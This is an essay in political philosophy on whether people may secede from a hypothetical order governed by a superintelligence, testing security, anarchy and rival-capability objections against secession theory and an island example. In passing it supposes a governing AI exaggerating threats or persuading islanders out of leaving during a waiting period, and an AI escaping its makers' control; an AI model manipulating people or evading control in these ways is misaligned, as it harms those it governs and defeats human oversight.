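# Security, anarchy and rival-capability objections to permitting exit from an AI-governed order

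## What leaving an AI-governed order would mean

Secession is the withdrawal of a group of people, with the territory they live on, from the authority that governs them. States usually resist it, and they tend to argue that the loss would leave them vulnerable, that it would lead to anarchy, and that other regions would follow. Philosophers paid the subject little attention until a few decades ago, when, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Secession* notes, attempted and successful secessions both became more common. Almost all of their arguments concern states run by humans. Those arguments may not hold for an AI-governed order, meaning a world, or most of one, in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) makes or enforces the highest-level decisions. An ordinary breakaway province might pose little threat to such an order,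 but one that built dangerous AI or weapons of its own might pose a serious threat.

Few writers have considered secession and superintelligence together. Theorists of secession had Quebec, Croatia or the American South in mind, while writers on superintelligence have mostly asked how to make it safe and what goals to give it. Anyone who studies exit from an AI-governed order therefore has to borrow arguments from one field and check whether they still work in the other.

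### Secession and the right to secede

A revolutionary wants to overthrow a government or fundamentally change it. An emigrant leaves without changing the state's borders. A secessionist rejects only the state's power to rule a particular group on a particular piece of land, and accepts its power to rule everyone else. The comparison comes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan's 1991 book on secession, which John Tomasi reviewed in *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*. It helps explain why secession causes so much trouble, since the departing group takes territory with it. The remainder is the smaller state left behind and the people still in it.

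Philosophers call secession consensual when the state agrees to it, as Sweden did when Norway left in 1905 after negotiations. Secession is unilateral when a group leaves without the state's consent and outside any constitutional procedure. In 1998, three years after a referendum in Quebec, Canada's Supreme Court held unanimously that the province could not lawfully leave by its own decision alone, but that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate terms, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Reference re Secession of Quebec*. A few constitutions contain a right to leave. Ethiopia's requires two super-majorities and a waiting period. Buchanan has argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the founders of a new union may need to offer a way out before wary members will join. People deciding whether to accept rule by an AI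 would have at least as much reason to ask for the same.

A "right to secede" can mean only a permission, so that the group does nothing wrong by leaving, or it can mean a claim-right, which also gives others a duty not to interfere. Two runners in a race each have permission to win, but neither has to let the other through. In the same way, a group might be free to try to leave while the state remains free to try to stop it. Kosovo is a rough legal parallel. The International Court of Justice found on 22 July 2010 that Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia two years earlier did not violate international law, as Cirkovic recounts in *An Analysis of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Kosovo's Unilateral Declaration*. But the Court did not say whether international law gave Kosovo a positive entitlement to declare independence, as the *Note on the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Kosovo* points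 out.

Even a claim-right can be overridden. A right that obliged everyone to stand aside while a secession set off a war would be hard to defend, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry interprets theorists as defending a *pro tanto* right, which binds other people unless something weighty enough defeats it. This leaves open what would be weighty enough, but anyone who wants to stop a group with such a right has to say what defeats it.

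Buchanan argues that only victims of serious injustice have a right to secede, and only as a last resort, a position he restated in *Federalism, Secession, and the Morality of Inclusion* (1995). This remedial-right theory treats secession much as many people treat revolution. The injustices he lists are large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and a state's persistent violation of agreements to let a minority govern itself. On this view, a state's claim to its territory rests on its providing justice there, so a state that fails badly enough loses the claim. The theory also gives governments a reason to act justly, since no group has a right to secede unilaterally from a just state. Critics reply that it overlooks the motive of most secessionists, who want their own country whether or not anyone has mistreated them. Buchanan can offer such groups substantial powers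 short of independence, including control over land, natural resources and taxes within the existing state.

Primary-right theorists believe that a group can have a right to leave even if nobody has wronged it. Some think a majority's choice is enough. Christopher Heath Wellman, in *A Theory of Secession* (2005), defends any group's right to secede if the new state and the remainder can both perform the functions that justify having states, such as securing a just peace. He compares secession to divorce, arguing that people who could leave an arranged marriage only by proving cruelty would not be free to choose their spouses. He does not extend the right to every household, because states need connected territory to perform their functions. Other primary-right theorists ground the right in nationhood, holding that a people with a shared culture or identity has a claim to its own state. David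 Miller, one of the best known of them, says only that it is a "strong claim". The usual objection to the nationalist version is that nearly every existing state contains several nations, often on the same land.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry criticises all of these theories for taking too little account of risk, a criticism that matters a great deal when AI is involved. Norway's departure endangered hardly anyone, and it would have been unreasonable for Sweden to demand proof of oppression first. Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia led to a war that well-informed people could foresee. Where the danger to innocent people is that high and the secessionists are not suffering serious injustice, outsiders have no duty to stand aside and may even have a duty to intervene. A claim-right is a right that others have a duty to respect, so on this argument the group has no claim-right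 to leave, rather than one that the risk outweighs. The entry's examples are wars, and whether a possible future AI belongs in the same category depends on how likely and how grave the danger is, which nobody can settle by analysing the concept of a right.

### An order run by a superintelligence

Nobody lives under an AI-governed order today, so leaving one is hypothetical. But people already plan around superintelligence, the technology such an order would need, though it could arrive without governing anything. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that is also a policy recommendation, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the plan think people can slow the development of superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

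The closest established idea to an AI-governed order is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton". Bostrom (2005) defines it in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom adds that the machine might be almost undetectable in daily life. It could enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and leave people to run very different societies.

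A group might be leaving any of a wide range of AI-governed orders. At one end is what the research organisation Forethought calls a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence that prevents a short list of grave harms and otherwise lets people govern themselves. At the other is a wise sovereign AI that makes all the important decisions. Forethought draws this contrast for colonies around other stars in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), and prefers the nightwatchman. The difference matters on Earth too. People who want to leave a sovereign AI are asking for ordinary self-government. Under a nightwatchman, people already have most of that, so those who want to leave are asking for freedom from the few prohibitions it enforces, which is much more worrying.

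Bostrom's main reason for accepting such an order is coordination, since a single agency could end arms races that separate powers cannot end by themselves. People might also accept it in the hope that a superintelligence might serve them better than they can serve themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a very advanced AI should act on the wishes that existing people would share if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as an ideal for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals, and warns against trying it on the first such machine.

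In a world of many states, people can emigrate from a failing one, and the example of better-run neighbours can inspire reform. Bostrom acknowledges that a bad singleton would remove those protections, and a whole civilisation would go wrong together. This reason to value exit has no close equivalent in the older debate about secession, where a person who could not secede from Sweden could still move to Denmark.

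Bostrom's definition has two further consequences for secession, although he does not discuss them. First, a group could leave a singleton only if the singleton let it. Secessionists have sometimes defeated an unwilling government, but no group could defeat an agency able to prevent every threat to its supremacy. Secessionists would therefore have to rely almost entirely on a claim-right, whereas past breakaway states could rely on armies and foreign allies. Second, granting a country on Earth full independence would seem to end the singleton, since Bostrom says that a world government would not count as one if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth. An order determined to stay supreme could offer generous autonomy, or independence that it could revoke, but not full independence. An AI-governed order that already shares the planet with outside powers would have less to lose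 by granting full independence.

### An island asks to leave

Suppose an island of two million people lies within an AI-governed order. It has good universities and a large data centre, and life there is safe and fairly comfortable. A clear majority of the islanders nonetheless votes to leave, and their representatives ask the order to let the island go.

Nobody has massacred the islanders, annexed their land or broken a promise of self-government. On the remedial-right theory, they therefore have no right to leave unilaterally, however many of them want to. Wellman's test is whether the island could govern itself decently and whether the remainder could do so without it. Two million people with universities could probably manage, and an order spanning most of the world would lose little tax revenue. The only ground his theory could give for refusal here is that the island's departure would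 endanger the peace.

Some islanders may object to rule by an AI as such, however well it governs. Buchanan's list does not cover them, because he drew it up for wrongs that human governments commit. The closest idea in the literature is the permanent minority, a group that disagrees with the basic purpose of its state and so cannot take comfort in the hope of winning next time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of people who want a theocracy in a country that separates church and state. It suggests that, on the philosopher Anna Stilz's account of legitimacy, a state's rule over such a minority may be illegitimate. Even then, the minority would have to show why it should get territory and full independence when self-government inside the existing order might be enough, and nobody has yet worked out a complete theory of when a minority should get them.

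Much depends on what the islanders want to do after they leave. They may want to live without advanced AI. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes that a superintelligence set aside an AI-free galaxy where people could do this. In that case, the islanders would close the data centre or use it for weather forecasts and payrolls. Any threat to the order would then come from later generations, who would inherit the universities and might change their minds, or from weapons that need no advanced AI.

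Or the islanders may want to build an advanced AI of their own, perhaps because they distrust the one that governs them. The data centre is then a large part of why independence appeals to them, and it is a security concern for the order from the first day. The concern is that the islanders will develop a rival capability, meaning an AI or weapon outside the order's control that could gravely harm the remainder or everyone. Even if they sincerely intend no harm, they could build something they turn out to be unable to control.

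Islanders who reject advanced AI would lose very little under a lasting ban on it, at least at first, but those who want their own AI would lose their reason for leaving.

Another reason to keep the islanders in the order might be their own good, since outside it they might be poorer or die of diseases it could have cured. That argument is about protecting people from themselves, while the objections from security, anarchy and rival capability are about protecting others. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, treated the two subjects in separate books, *Harm to Others* (1984) and *Harm to Self* (1986). Wellman also separates them. He is not enthusiastic about secession and suspects that closer international unions would benefit people more, but he thinks people often have a right to do what is not in their interest.

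An AI that escaped its makers' control might kill the islanders first and then everyone else, but only the danger to everyone else belongs to the security objection. Some islanders also did not choose to leave, because they voted to stay or are children. Their claims are serious, but such claims arise in any secession, and they concern how the new country would treat its own people rather than what it could do to outsiders.

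Apart from the islanders' own welfare, three questions remain. May the order refuse to let the island leave because of what its people might later build? If not, may it let them leave only if they accept lasting limits, such as a ban on advanced AI? And when do those limits become so intrusive that the islanders no longer have a real right to secede?

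## Refusing exit because the rest would be left vulnerable

A state that lets a region go may become easier to attack. The region may contain the mountains that made the old border defensible, or the port where the navy is based. The state also loses taxpayers, recruits and perhaps oil fields. If the new country later allies with the old state's enemy, that enemy gains a foothold. This can happen even if the secessionists wish their former fellow citizens well, and the people left in greater danger usually had no vote on the secession.

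The political scientist Ahsan Butt thinks this fear largely explains how governments treat secessionists. In *Secession and Security* (2017), he argues that a government facing a demand for independence uses force if it expects a war afterwards. His chapter *An External Security Theory of Secessionist Conflict* argues that secession shifts the balance of power towards two sets of possible enemies. The departing group gains an army, its own taxes and trade policy, and perhaps immigrants from a diaspora. The old state's existing rivals also gain, because it now has less land and fewer people, and this would weaken it against them even if the new country turned out to be feeble. When Pakistan lost its eastern half in 1971, it lost about half its population, and India's advantage in material capabilities rose from 4.6 to 1 in 1970 to 6.7 to 1 in 1972.

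Even a friendly separation can leave the remaining state open to attack. Ethiopia's government, tired of decades of fighting, welcomed Eritrea's vote for independence in 1993, and observers expected the two countries to live in peace. Five years later Eritrea attacked over a border dispute, and the war killed between 70,000 and 200,000 people in two years.

A departing group may sincerely promise to keep the peace, but once it has its own army, nothing holds it to the promise. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem. The old state knows about the problem and knows that it is stronger now than it will be after the border moves, so if it expects a war eventually, it does better to fight now. Butt applies the same reasoning to offers of autonomy, since a regional government with its own budget and police makes the next attempt at secession easier. The Ottoman leader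 Enver Pasha reasoned this way about Armenia in the early twentieth century. He feared that an Armenian state of five or six hundred thousand people would attract immigrants until it had millions and became "another Bulgaria", and he concluded that the Ottomans had to prevent even the smallest Armenian state.

### How far the fear explains what states do

Butt argues that a government can come to expect war either because the group's identity is deeply opposed to the identity on which the state is built, or because the state's region has a history of wars. How much violence the government then uses depends on how much help its rivals give the secessionists, because foreign help both makes the secessionists harder to defeat and makes the government's leaders and soldiers feel betrayed.

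In the book's introduction, *Ins and Outs of Separatist War*, Butt counts 163 movements for independence or substantial autonomy after 1946, of which 75 led to full-scale war. He studies a few cases closely, using diplomatic archives, newspapers and more than 110 interviews with officials, insurgents, journalists and scholars. Where he can, he compares cases that are alike in most respects. Pakistan treated the Bengalis far more brutally in 1971 than it treated the Baloch two years later, and India was harsher in Kashmir than in Assam at about the same time. Such comparisons within one country count against explanations based on factors that stayed the same, such as the number of ethnic groups a government has to deal with. He then tests the theory on the Ottoman Armenians between 1908 and 1915, Israel and the Palestinians, the American Civil War, and the peaceful separations of Norway from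 Sweden and Slovakia from the Czech lands.

The method is good at showing what leaders worried about but less good at showing how often security decides the matter, because Butt picked several of the cases for their extreme outcomes. In his conclusion, *Security and Separatism in the Contemporary World*, he also acknowledges that although the fear of war is enough to produce coercion, governments may coerce for other reasons. His example is Spain, which belongs to the European Union and NATO and has no reason that he can see to fear a new border, but still denies Catalonia independence. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of danger, and presumably this would be equally true of an AI-governed order.

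Butt's account explains what states do but doesn't justify it. Some of his cases are among the worst crimes of the twentieth century. Enver Pasha's government committed genocide against the Armenians during the First World War. Pakistan's army attacked universities and wiped out whole villages to keep East Pakistan, in a war that killed many hundreds of thousands of people, and the country broke up anyway. If a state could refuse exit whenever it felt threatened, the most frightened governments would have the widest permission to use force. On Butt's account, states always have reason to be frightened, because underestimating a threat is so dangerous that they plan for the worst.

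Force is not always the only way to deal with the danger. Butt suggests that outside powers could promise to defend the old state, and could press its rivals not to side with the secessionists. His example, which he admits is speculative, is that the United States could have offered Pakistan military aid and a security partnership in 1971 in return for restraint towards the Bengalis. He doubts governments will often do this, because they have little to gain from it. But where such a guarantee is available and credible, a state cannot say it had to keep the region to be safe.

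### When vulnerability could justify refusal

Self-defence is the obvious moral basis for the argument, but it can support either side. According to John Tomasi's review, *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, Allen Buchanan held in his 1991 book on secession that a group may secede to save its members from extermination by their own state, even if it had no earlier claim to the land. His example was a group of Polish Jews who fought between 1941 and 1945 to keep a sanctuary in German-occupied Poland. A state that would face conquest without a certain territory can appeal to the same principle to keep it.

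Buchanan's wider theory limits this argument because it makes a state's claim to territory depend on justice. A government that massacres a minority cannot refuse to let the survivors secede on the grounds that their departure would weaken its defences. Germany could not have used this argument against the Polish Jews. A just state need not show that it is in danger, because on Buchanan's theory nobody has a unilateral right to leave it. The self-defence argument is therefore needed mainly against people who accept a primary right to secede, and they have had to say how much vulnerability justifies refusing exit.

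Harry Beran, who defended such a right in 1984, started from consent. As Webb (2006), in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, explains, Beran thought that people owe a state only what they have freely agreed to, so that if most of a group want to leave, the others should normally let them. But he accepted several grounds for refusing:

- the group is too small to take on the basic responsibilities of a state;
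- it will not let smaller groups within it secede in their turn;
- it wants to exploit or oppress a minority that cannot secede;
- its departure would create an enclave inside the existing state;
- its land is culturally, economically or militarily essential to that state;
- its land holds a disproportionate share of the state's economic resources.

The fifth ground is the strategic argument, and a lot depends on the word "essential". Almost any territory is useful to an army, so if usefulness were enough to refuse exit, Beran's right would apply only where the military did not object.

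This exception may seem odd in a theory based on consent, since the people on the essential land never agreed to be essential. Webb's criticism of Beran suggests a reason for it. Parents have duties to their children, and doctors to their patients, that they cannot cancel by withdrawing consent, because the other person is vulnerable and depends on them. Webb does not apply the point to defence, but one could. The inhabitants of a region that guards the only pass into a country might owe something to the people behind it, even without having agreed to it.

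Wellman's test is easier to apply, since it requires only that the new state and the remainder could both still perform "the requisite political functions". In a later book with Andrew Altman, the main function is protecting human rights. The test follows from his view that a state may rule a piece of land because it needs the land to protect people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the state's claim to the land therefore becomes weak once it could protect everyone else without it. According to the entry, Wellman is vague about which functions count. Still, a state plainly does not fail the test just by becoming weaker. Pakistan fell well behind India in 1971 but went on functioning as a state, so under Wellman's test its loss of power alone would not have justified refusing the Bengalis.

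Suppose the remainder would fail only because a neighbour would invade it. In *Secession and Political Capacity*, Angell and Huseby (2023) argue that other parties' unjust behaviour should not affect whether a group has a right to secede. A small people that cannot fight off an invader still has a right to govern itself, and the invader violates that right. They add that without this rule, a state could veto any secession by threatening to wreck its own ability to function, for instance by poisoning its citizens' drinking water.

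If the rule also covers aggressors who threaten the remainder, it removes most of the strategic argument, because states mainly fear aggression by a third party after a secession. But the poisoning case does not justify extending the rule that far. A government that poisons its own water is the wrongdoer and should not benefit from it. People who would face an invasion because their neighbours left have done nothing wrong, and they can reasonably ask the secessionists to take the invader into account.

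Altman and Wellman do allow for that, holding that the right to secede "ought to give way" if a group cannot exercise it without jeopardising global peace and human rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds this inconsistent. On Wellman's theory, a high risk that one of the two states will fail means that there is no right to secede, while an equally serious risk of a regional war means only that the right is outweighed. The entry also points out that two viable states can go to war with each other, so the viability requirement misses some of the worst dangers. Either way, others may stop the group from leaving. But if the group has a right that is outweighed, it is plausibly still owed something, such as generous self-government or another chance to leave when the danger has passed.

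### The island and a superintelligence

None of these writers had an AI-governed order in mind, and the strategic argument changes considerably when applied to the island of two million people. Suppose first that the superintelligence has an overwhelming lead over everyone else. States value coastlines and naval bases because they help to stop armies, but this order could stop any army without them. If it is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, it has no outside rival that could benefit from the loss of the island. It would also lose only a tiny share of its population. On Wellman's view of territory, an order that can keep everyone else safe without the island has very little claim to keep it.

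The commitment problem is also much less serious for an order whose lead is secure. Ethiopia and Pakistan had reason to worry about the future because they would be weaker then. An order with a secure lead can let the island go, watch what happens, and respond if the islanders turn hostile, almost as easily as it could stop them now. A superintelligence would probably also know far more than any government about what the islanders intend, so it would have less excuse to plan for the worst case. But the islanders might be unable to check its assessment, and it could exaggerate the threat, as human governments have done.

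The case for refusal is stronger if the order has a near-equal rival. Suppose two superintelligences each govern half the world, and the island lies close to the line between them. Its beaches might still not matter much, but its data centre, undersea cables and any coastal sensors might. When two powers are closely matched, a modest gain for one could tip the balance, and each has grounds to fear that the other will move in once the island is independent. This is close to the situation Butt describes, and his remedies apply to it. The rival could pledge to leave the island alone, or the islanders could give up whatever makes their land dangerous to the order. Norway destroyed its border forts in 1905 to make its independence easier for Sweden to accept. Such offers do not always work. Palestinian leaders accepted in the 1990s that a future state would be demilitarised, but Butt notes that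 this brought them no closer to having one because the distrust was too great. The case for refusal therefore depends heavily on whether two superintelligences could verify each other's promises better than human governments can.

Scarce resources could also revive the argument. If the island's factories made most of the order's advanced chips, or its power stations ran a large part of the order's computing, Beran would have two grounds for refusal, because the land would be economically essential and would hold a disproportionate share of the resources. For Wellman, the viability requirement would block exit if the remainder could no longer protect its people, for example because hospitals and water systems would fail without the chips, but not if the remainder would merely grow more slowly.

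Even in the harder case, the order might not need to keep the island. Wellman holds that a resource-rich region can sometimes leave on condition that it keeps sharing what the remainder needs. The usual reply, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that no court or police force can hold a new country to such a bargain in the way they can hold a divorced spouse to maintenance payments. But an AI-governed order with an overwhelming lead could enforce a supply agreement quite easily, so the analogy with divorce would hold in this case. People can also build chip factories and power stations elsewhere. If the shortage would last five years, that is a reason to postpone independence for five years, not to refuse it permanently.

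That leaves the possibility that the departing group itself becomes the rival. Butt treats the new state as one of the two threats that secession creates, but for the states he studies, population limits that threat, because a country of two million people can raise only so many soldiers. If the islanders used their data centre to build a powerful AI, their small population might do little to limit the harm they could cause, and the order would have reason to worry even if the land had no military value and held nothing that anyone else needed.

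## Refusing exit because it would lead to anarchy or further secessions

A government that could easily spare one region may still refuse to let it go because it expects others to ask for the same. An AI-governed order might lose little if one island left, but another island might ask next, then a city, and eventually part of the first island might want to leave the rest of it. People who argue this way usually conclude that the first request should be refused.

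### Lincoln's argument from precedent

The best-known version of this objection comes from Abraham Lincoln. By the time he became president on 4 March 1861, seven Southern states had declared that they were leaving the United States. In his *First Inaugural Address*, Lincoln argued that no constitution can settle every question in advance. The American one, for example, left open whether Congress could ban slavery in the western territories. People divide into a majority and a minority on such questions, and one side has to give way or government comes to an end. If the minority secedes instead, it sets a precedent for its own minorities to secede the next time they lose. Lincoln asked why part of the new Southern confederacy should not leave it in turn "a year or two hence", since the Southern states did not all have the same interests and their people were getting used to the idea of leaving.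 He concluded that rejecting majority rule must lead to either anarchy or despotism, because unanimity is impossible and permanent rule by a minority is unacceptable.

He accepted that a minority could justly revolt if a majority took away a vital right that the constitution plainly gave the minority, but he denied that this had happened to the South. His view is fairly close to Allen Buchanan's remedial-right theory.

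Lincoln argued that people who claim a right to leave whenever they lose a vote cannot consistently deny it to their own minorities. He also predicted that those minorities would use it, which is a separate claim that needs evidence.

In *Lincoln on Secession* (2003), the philosophers Peter Lindsay and Christopher Heath Wellman reply mainly to the point about consistency, which they call the "Russian Doll" argument. They object first that it is never enough to show that allowing something once will lead to many repetitions, because the repetitions must also be harmful. If one person puts on trousers one leg at a time and everyone else does the same, no harm results. One person throwing away batteries does no measurable damage either, but if that example led everyone to throw theirs away, there would be a case against allowing even the first person to do it.

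Lincoln's argument therefore needs two unstated premises, that unlimited division would be very harmful and that nobody can permit some secessions without permitting all of them. Lindsay and Wellman accept the first but reject the second. Governments ban drunk driving without banning all driving, and they could similarly forbid only the secessions that are likely to cause instability. Lindsay and Wellman add that a ban on all secession would condemn the American Revolution, although Lincoln could have answered that the colonists were exercising the right to revolt, which he had conceded. They are not defending the Confederacy, and they think Lincoln could have justifiably objected that the South meant to set up a state that allowed slavery.

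Some defenders of secession are happy to let seceding groups split further. Harry Beran even requires a departing group to let its own minorities leave in turn.

The comparison with driving is weaker than it looks, because a police officer can give a driver a breath test that the driver did not choose, and no one has that role when a region leaves a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this problem for Wellman's later work with Andrew Altman, in which the effect on future secessions has no bearing on whether a group has a right to leave. If other countries do not interfere when a harmless group secedes, they may help to establish a custom that any local majority can form its own state. Groups that fail Altman and Wellman's own tests will then appeal to that custom, with no impartial institution to turn them away. In *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*, the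 political scientist James Fearon similarly argues that nobody can judge case by case whether to split up a state to end an ethnic war, because each partition changes the incentives of people elsewhere.

A superintelligence could do much of what the police officer does. It could probably estimate better than any foreign ministry whether a departure would lead to war, and it could enforce a refusal. Letting one harmless group go would not make it less able to stop a harmful one later. This makes it easier to accept Lindsay and Wellman's view that permitting some secessions does not mean permitting all of them. The order would still have an interest in the cases it judged, but that is a reason to want an impartial judge, not to refuse everyone.

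The rest of Lincoln's argument is also hard to apply to an AI-governed order, because he was defending majority rule. Losing a vote was tolerable, he thought, partly because the losers could win the next one. In the same speech he warned that if Supreme Court rulings irrevocably fixed policy on vital questions, the people would "have ceased to be their own rulers". People who live under a sovereign AI that makes all the important decisions have given up much more than that, and they have no next election to wait for. Under a nightwatchman, which enforces only a few prohibitions, people may still elect the governments that run their daily lives. Lincoln's reasoning would then apply to a region that wanted to leave one of those governments, but it would apply to a region that wanted to escape the prohibitions only if a majority had adopted them and could still change them.

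### Threats to leave

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1991 that a democratic constitution should not contain a right to secede, although he accepted that secession is sometimes morally justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he thought a constitution should push citizens into the hard work of persuading each other on grounds of principle, with as little strategic bargaining as possible. He drew on the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that people who can easily leave a failing organisation have less reason to stay and improve it. A minority with a right to secede could leave when it lost. Even without leaving, it could threaten to, and if the others were afraid of losing it, the threat would work as a veto over majority decisions.

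Buchanan replied that a constitution can make leaving possible without making it easy. Amending the United States Constitution takes one supermajority in Congress and another among the states, and few people think this power has destroyed American democracy. A right to secede could have similar hurdles, including a waiting period, so that a region could not credibly threaten to leave over every lost vote. Ethiopia's constitution has hurdles of this kind. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but setting the hurdles is difficult because they must be high enough to prevent the veto Sunstein described and low enough that a region could still use the right.

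A threat to leave works only when the departure would hurt the people who stay, so most groups would have little leverage under a superintelligence. The exception is a group that could build a dangerous AI. If the islanders kept their data centre, a threat to leave would also be a threat to build such an AI, and it might be easier to offer them concessions. Other regions would then have a reason to acquire data centres even if they did not want independence.

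Buchanan's hurdles would not help much with this. Supermajorities and waiting periods screen out bluffs and passing moods, but a patient, nearly unanimous group can still be dangerous. A waiting period would also give a superintelligence time to persuade the islanders not to leave. Human governments do this too, and there is nothing wrong with giving people good reasons to stay. But if the AI could change almost anyone's mind about almost anything, a second vote would reveal very little about what the islanders wanted. Limiting the order's campaigning during the waiting period would matter more than the length of the wait.

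Bargaining is also less obviously bad where there is no democracy to protect. Sunstein wanted minorities to argue their case to their fellow citizens because those citizens could be persuaded and had the power to act. Where an AI makes the decisions and nobody can vote it out, threatening to leave may be one of the few ways a minority can make its complaints count.

### Whether secessions spread

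Governments behave as if they feared a precedent. They often justify refusing secession by pointing to a region's economic value, military importance or place in the national story. But Griffiths (2017) points out in *Who Counts?* that these reasons explain only some cases, since states often fight long and costly wars over territory of low value. The political scientist Barbara Walter thinks they fight these wars for the sake of their reputation. She borrows the idea from economics, where an established firm may start a ruinous price war with one new competitor to scare off the next. In *Reputation and Civil War*, she argues that Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh had little to do with those places and were meant to warn the country's other minorities against trying to secede. She supports the theory with laboratory experiments on undergraduates, statistics on self-determination movements,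 and case studies of Indonesia and the Philippines.

If she is right, governments should be toughest where they have the most potential separatists to discourage. *Building Reputation* (Walter 2006) tested this on movements active between 1956 and 2002, using the number of ethnic groups in a country as a measure of how many challengers its government might face later. It found that governments with more groups, and with more valuable land at stake, were significantly less likely to make concessions.

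Walter's finding has not held up well. Her main analysis covered 86 movements in 51 countries and over-represented violent movements and poorer countries. In *SDM*, Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) assembled a much larger list of 464 self-determination movements in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012. They also found that Walter had missed many concessions. She had recorded none for the Nagas, who got their own state within India in 1963, or for the Eritreans, who got independence. Of the 51 movements they could compare directly, Walter had coded 59 per cent as receiving no concession, against 4 per cent in their data, or 16 per cent on a stricter definition. The effect of the number of ethnic groups disappeared when they put their figures into her model, and also when they kept her figures but removed India. In a new analysis of 101 movements, governments of countries with more ethnic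 groups were if anything more willing to make concessions.

Ahsan Butt's comparisons within single countries also count against Walter's explanation. But Sambanis and colleagues suggest that precedent does matter to governments, though only between similar cases. Defeating a weak movement will not frighten a strong one, and independence for Puerto Rico, a US territory rather than a state, need not set a precedent for Texas.

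Governments could be wrong to fear precedents, so researchers have also looked at what happens to other groups after one group gets what it wants. Ayres and Saideman (2000), in *Testing the International and Domestic Determinants of Separatism*, studied minorities around the world in the mid-1990s, about a third of which were actively separatist. Having separatist ethnic kin in a nearby country raised the probability that a group was separatist by nearly 40 per cent. Groups in the regions with the most successful secessions were also more likely to be separatist, but this effect vanished when the researchers left out Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where the collapse of communism had affected everyone at once. The closest test of Lincoln's prediction was whether a group was more likely to want independence when other groups in the same country did. Some of their models showed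 this effect, but it disappeared once they took all the other factors into account.

Even the link between ethnic kin is hard to interpret. Ayres and Saideman observed the groups at about the same time, so they could not tell who had influenced whom, or whether something else had made both groups separatist. They also point out that one secession can discourage others. Someone watching Yugoslavia fall apart might have been encouraged by Slovenia or horrified by Bosnia. *The risk of domino secessions*, a study of the Western Balkans, traces such links through the perceptions of political elites, whose expectations and strategies can change with the outcome of a conflict elsewhere.

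Erika Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, examined the years after the Cold War and found that groups were no more likely to take up arms when other groups nearby had won territorial concessions. To try to explain why her results differed from Walter's, Nils-Christian Bormann and Burcu Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, followed 723 ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013. They separated autonomy that governments granted in peacetime from autonomy that groups won by fighting. Only autonomy won by fighting seemed to lead to new rebellions, mainly among groups that had neither autonomy nor a share in the central government. Those groups' chance of starting a civil war rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year, a large increase for such a rare event, and the effect had almost gone after ten years.

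India illustrates the pattern. In the 1950s, Jawaharlal Nehru's government made concessions to peaceful movements that wanted states based on language, but refused to deal with violent ones. Other language groups made their own demands but did not organise armed revolts. From the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi negotiated with extremists to weaken her rivals, and violent movements for autonomy spread across the north-east. A rebel leader from the Bodo people said in 1989 that the government negotiated only with groups that showed their force.

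The difference between peaceful and violent concessions is less certain than the Indian example suggests. Bormann and Savun's estimate for peaceful concessions is imprecise, and the gap between the two kinds is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Their study is also about civil war, so its results would not reflect a wave of peaceful requests, and Nehru's concessions did lead to more requests. Most of what researchers know about whether concessions encourage other groups to follow comes from cases of autonomy, because governments rarely let anyone leave. In the random sample of 106 movements that Sambanis and colleagues studied in detail, only 10 of 303 concessions concerned independence.

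Still, the evidence gives little support to the idea that one departure sets off an unstoppable chain of others. It also suggests that the most dangerous policy for a government is to refuse every peaceful request to leave and later give in to force.

### What a superintelligence would have to prove

In Walter's theory, a government fights the first separatists because other potential separatists do not know how strong or determined it is. An order with an overwhelming lead would not need to prove its strength, so making an example of the islanders would only frighten people. Other groups might still be unsure what the order would allow, but it could publish the conditions under which a group may leave and stick to them. If reputations carry over only between similar cases, as Sambanis and colleagues suggest, then letting an island leave to live without advanced AI would set a precedent for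 other islands that want the same thing, but would not encourage a group that wanted to build weapons.

An order facing a near-equal rival is in a different position, because the rival might take a departure as a sign of weakness, particularly if it had helped the secessionists. The order would then have some reason to look tough, as human governments do.

No group could defeat a singleton in battle, but one might secretly build a dangerous AI or weapon and then ask to leave. If the order agreed out of fear, other groups would learn to arm first and negotiate afterwards, just as the Bodo leader learned from the Indian government. To keep such cases rare, the order should be more willing to let groups leave if they ask openly and have not armed themselves.

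### Many small exits

All this assumes that the order can judge departures one at a time, which may be a mistake for some dangers. Drunk driving is dangerous each time someone does it, so the law can pick out the dangerous drivers and leave the rest alone. Exits from an AI-governed order might be more like Lindsay and Wellman's batteries. If each departing group had a small chance of building something catastrophic, the order could correctly judge every request to be low-risk and approve them all, while the total danger grew with the number of groups outside.

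Many groups could ask to leave. Sambanis and colleagues counted 327 movements for self-determination that were still active in 2012. In their random sample, a little under half the movements demanded independence, or union with another country, at some point. If the same share holds for the active movements, about 150 might want to leave a world order that inherited their demands. Existing countries could ask to leave too, as could people who had no interest in nationalism but objected to living under an AI. Some of the old grievances might fade if the order governed well, so this is only a rough guide.

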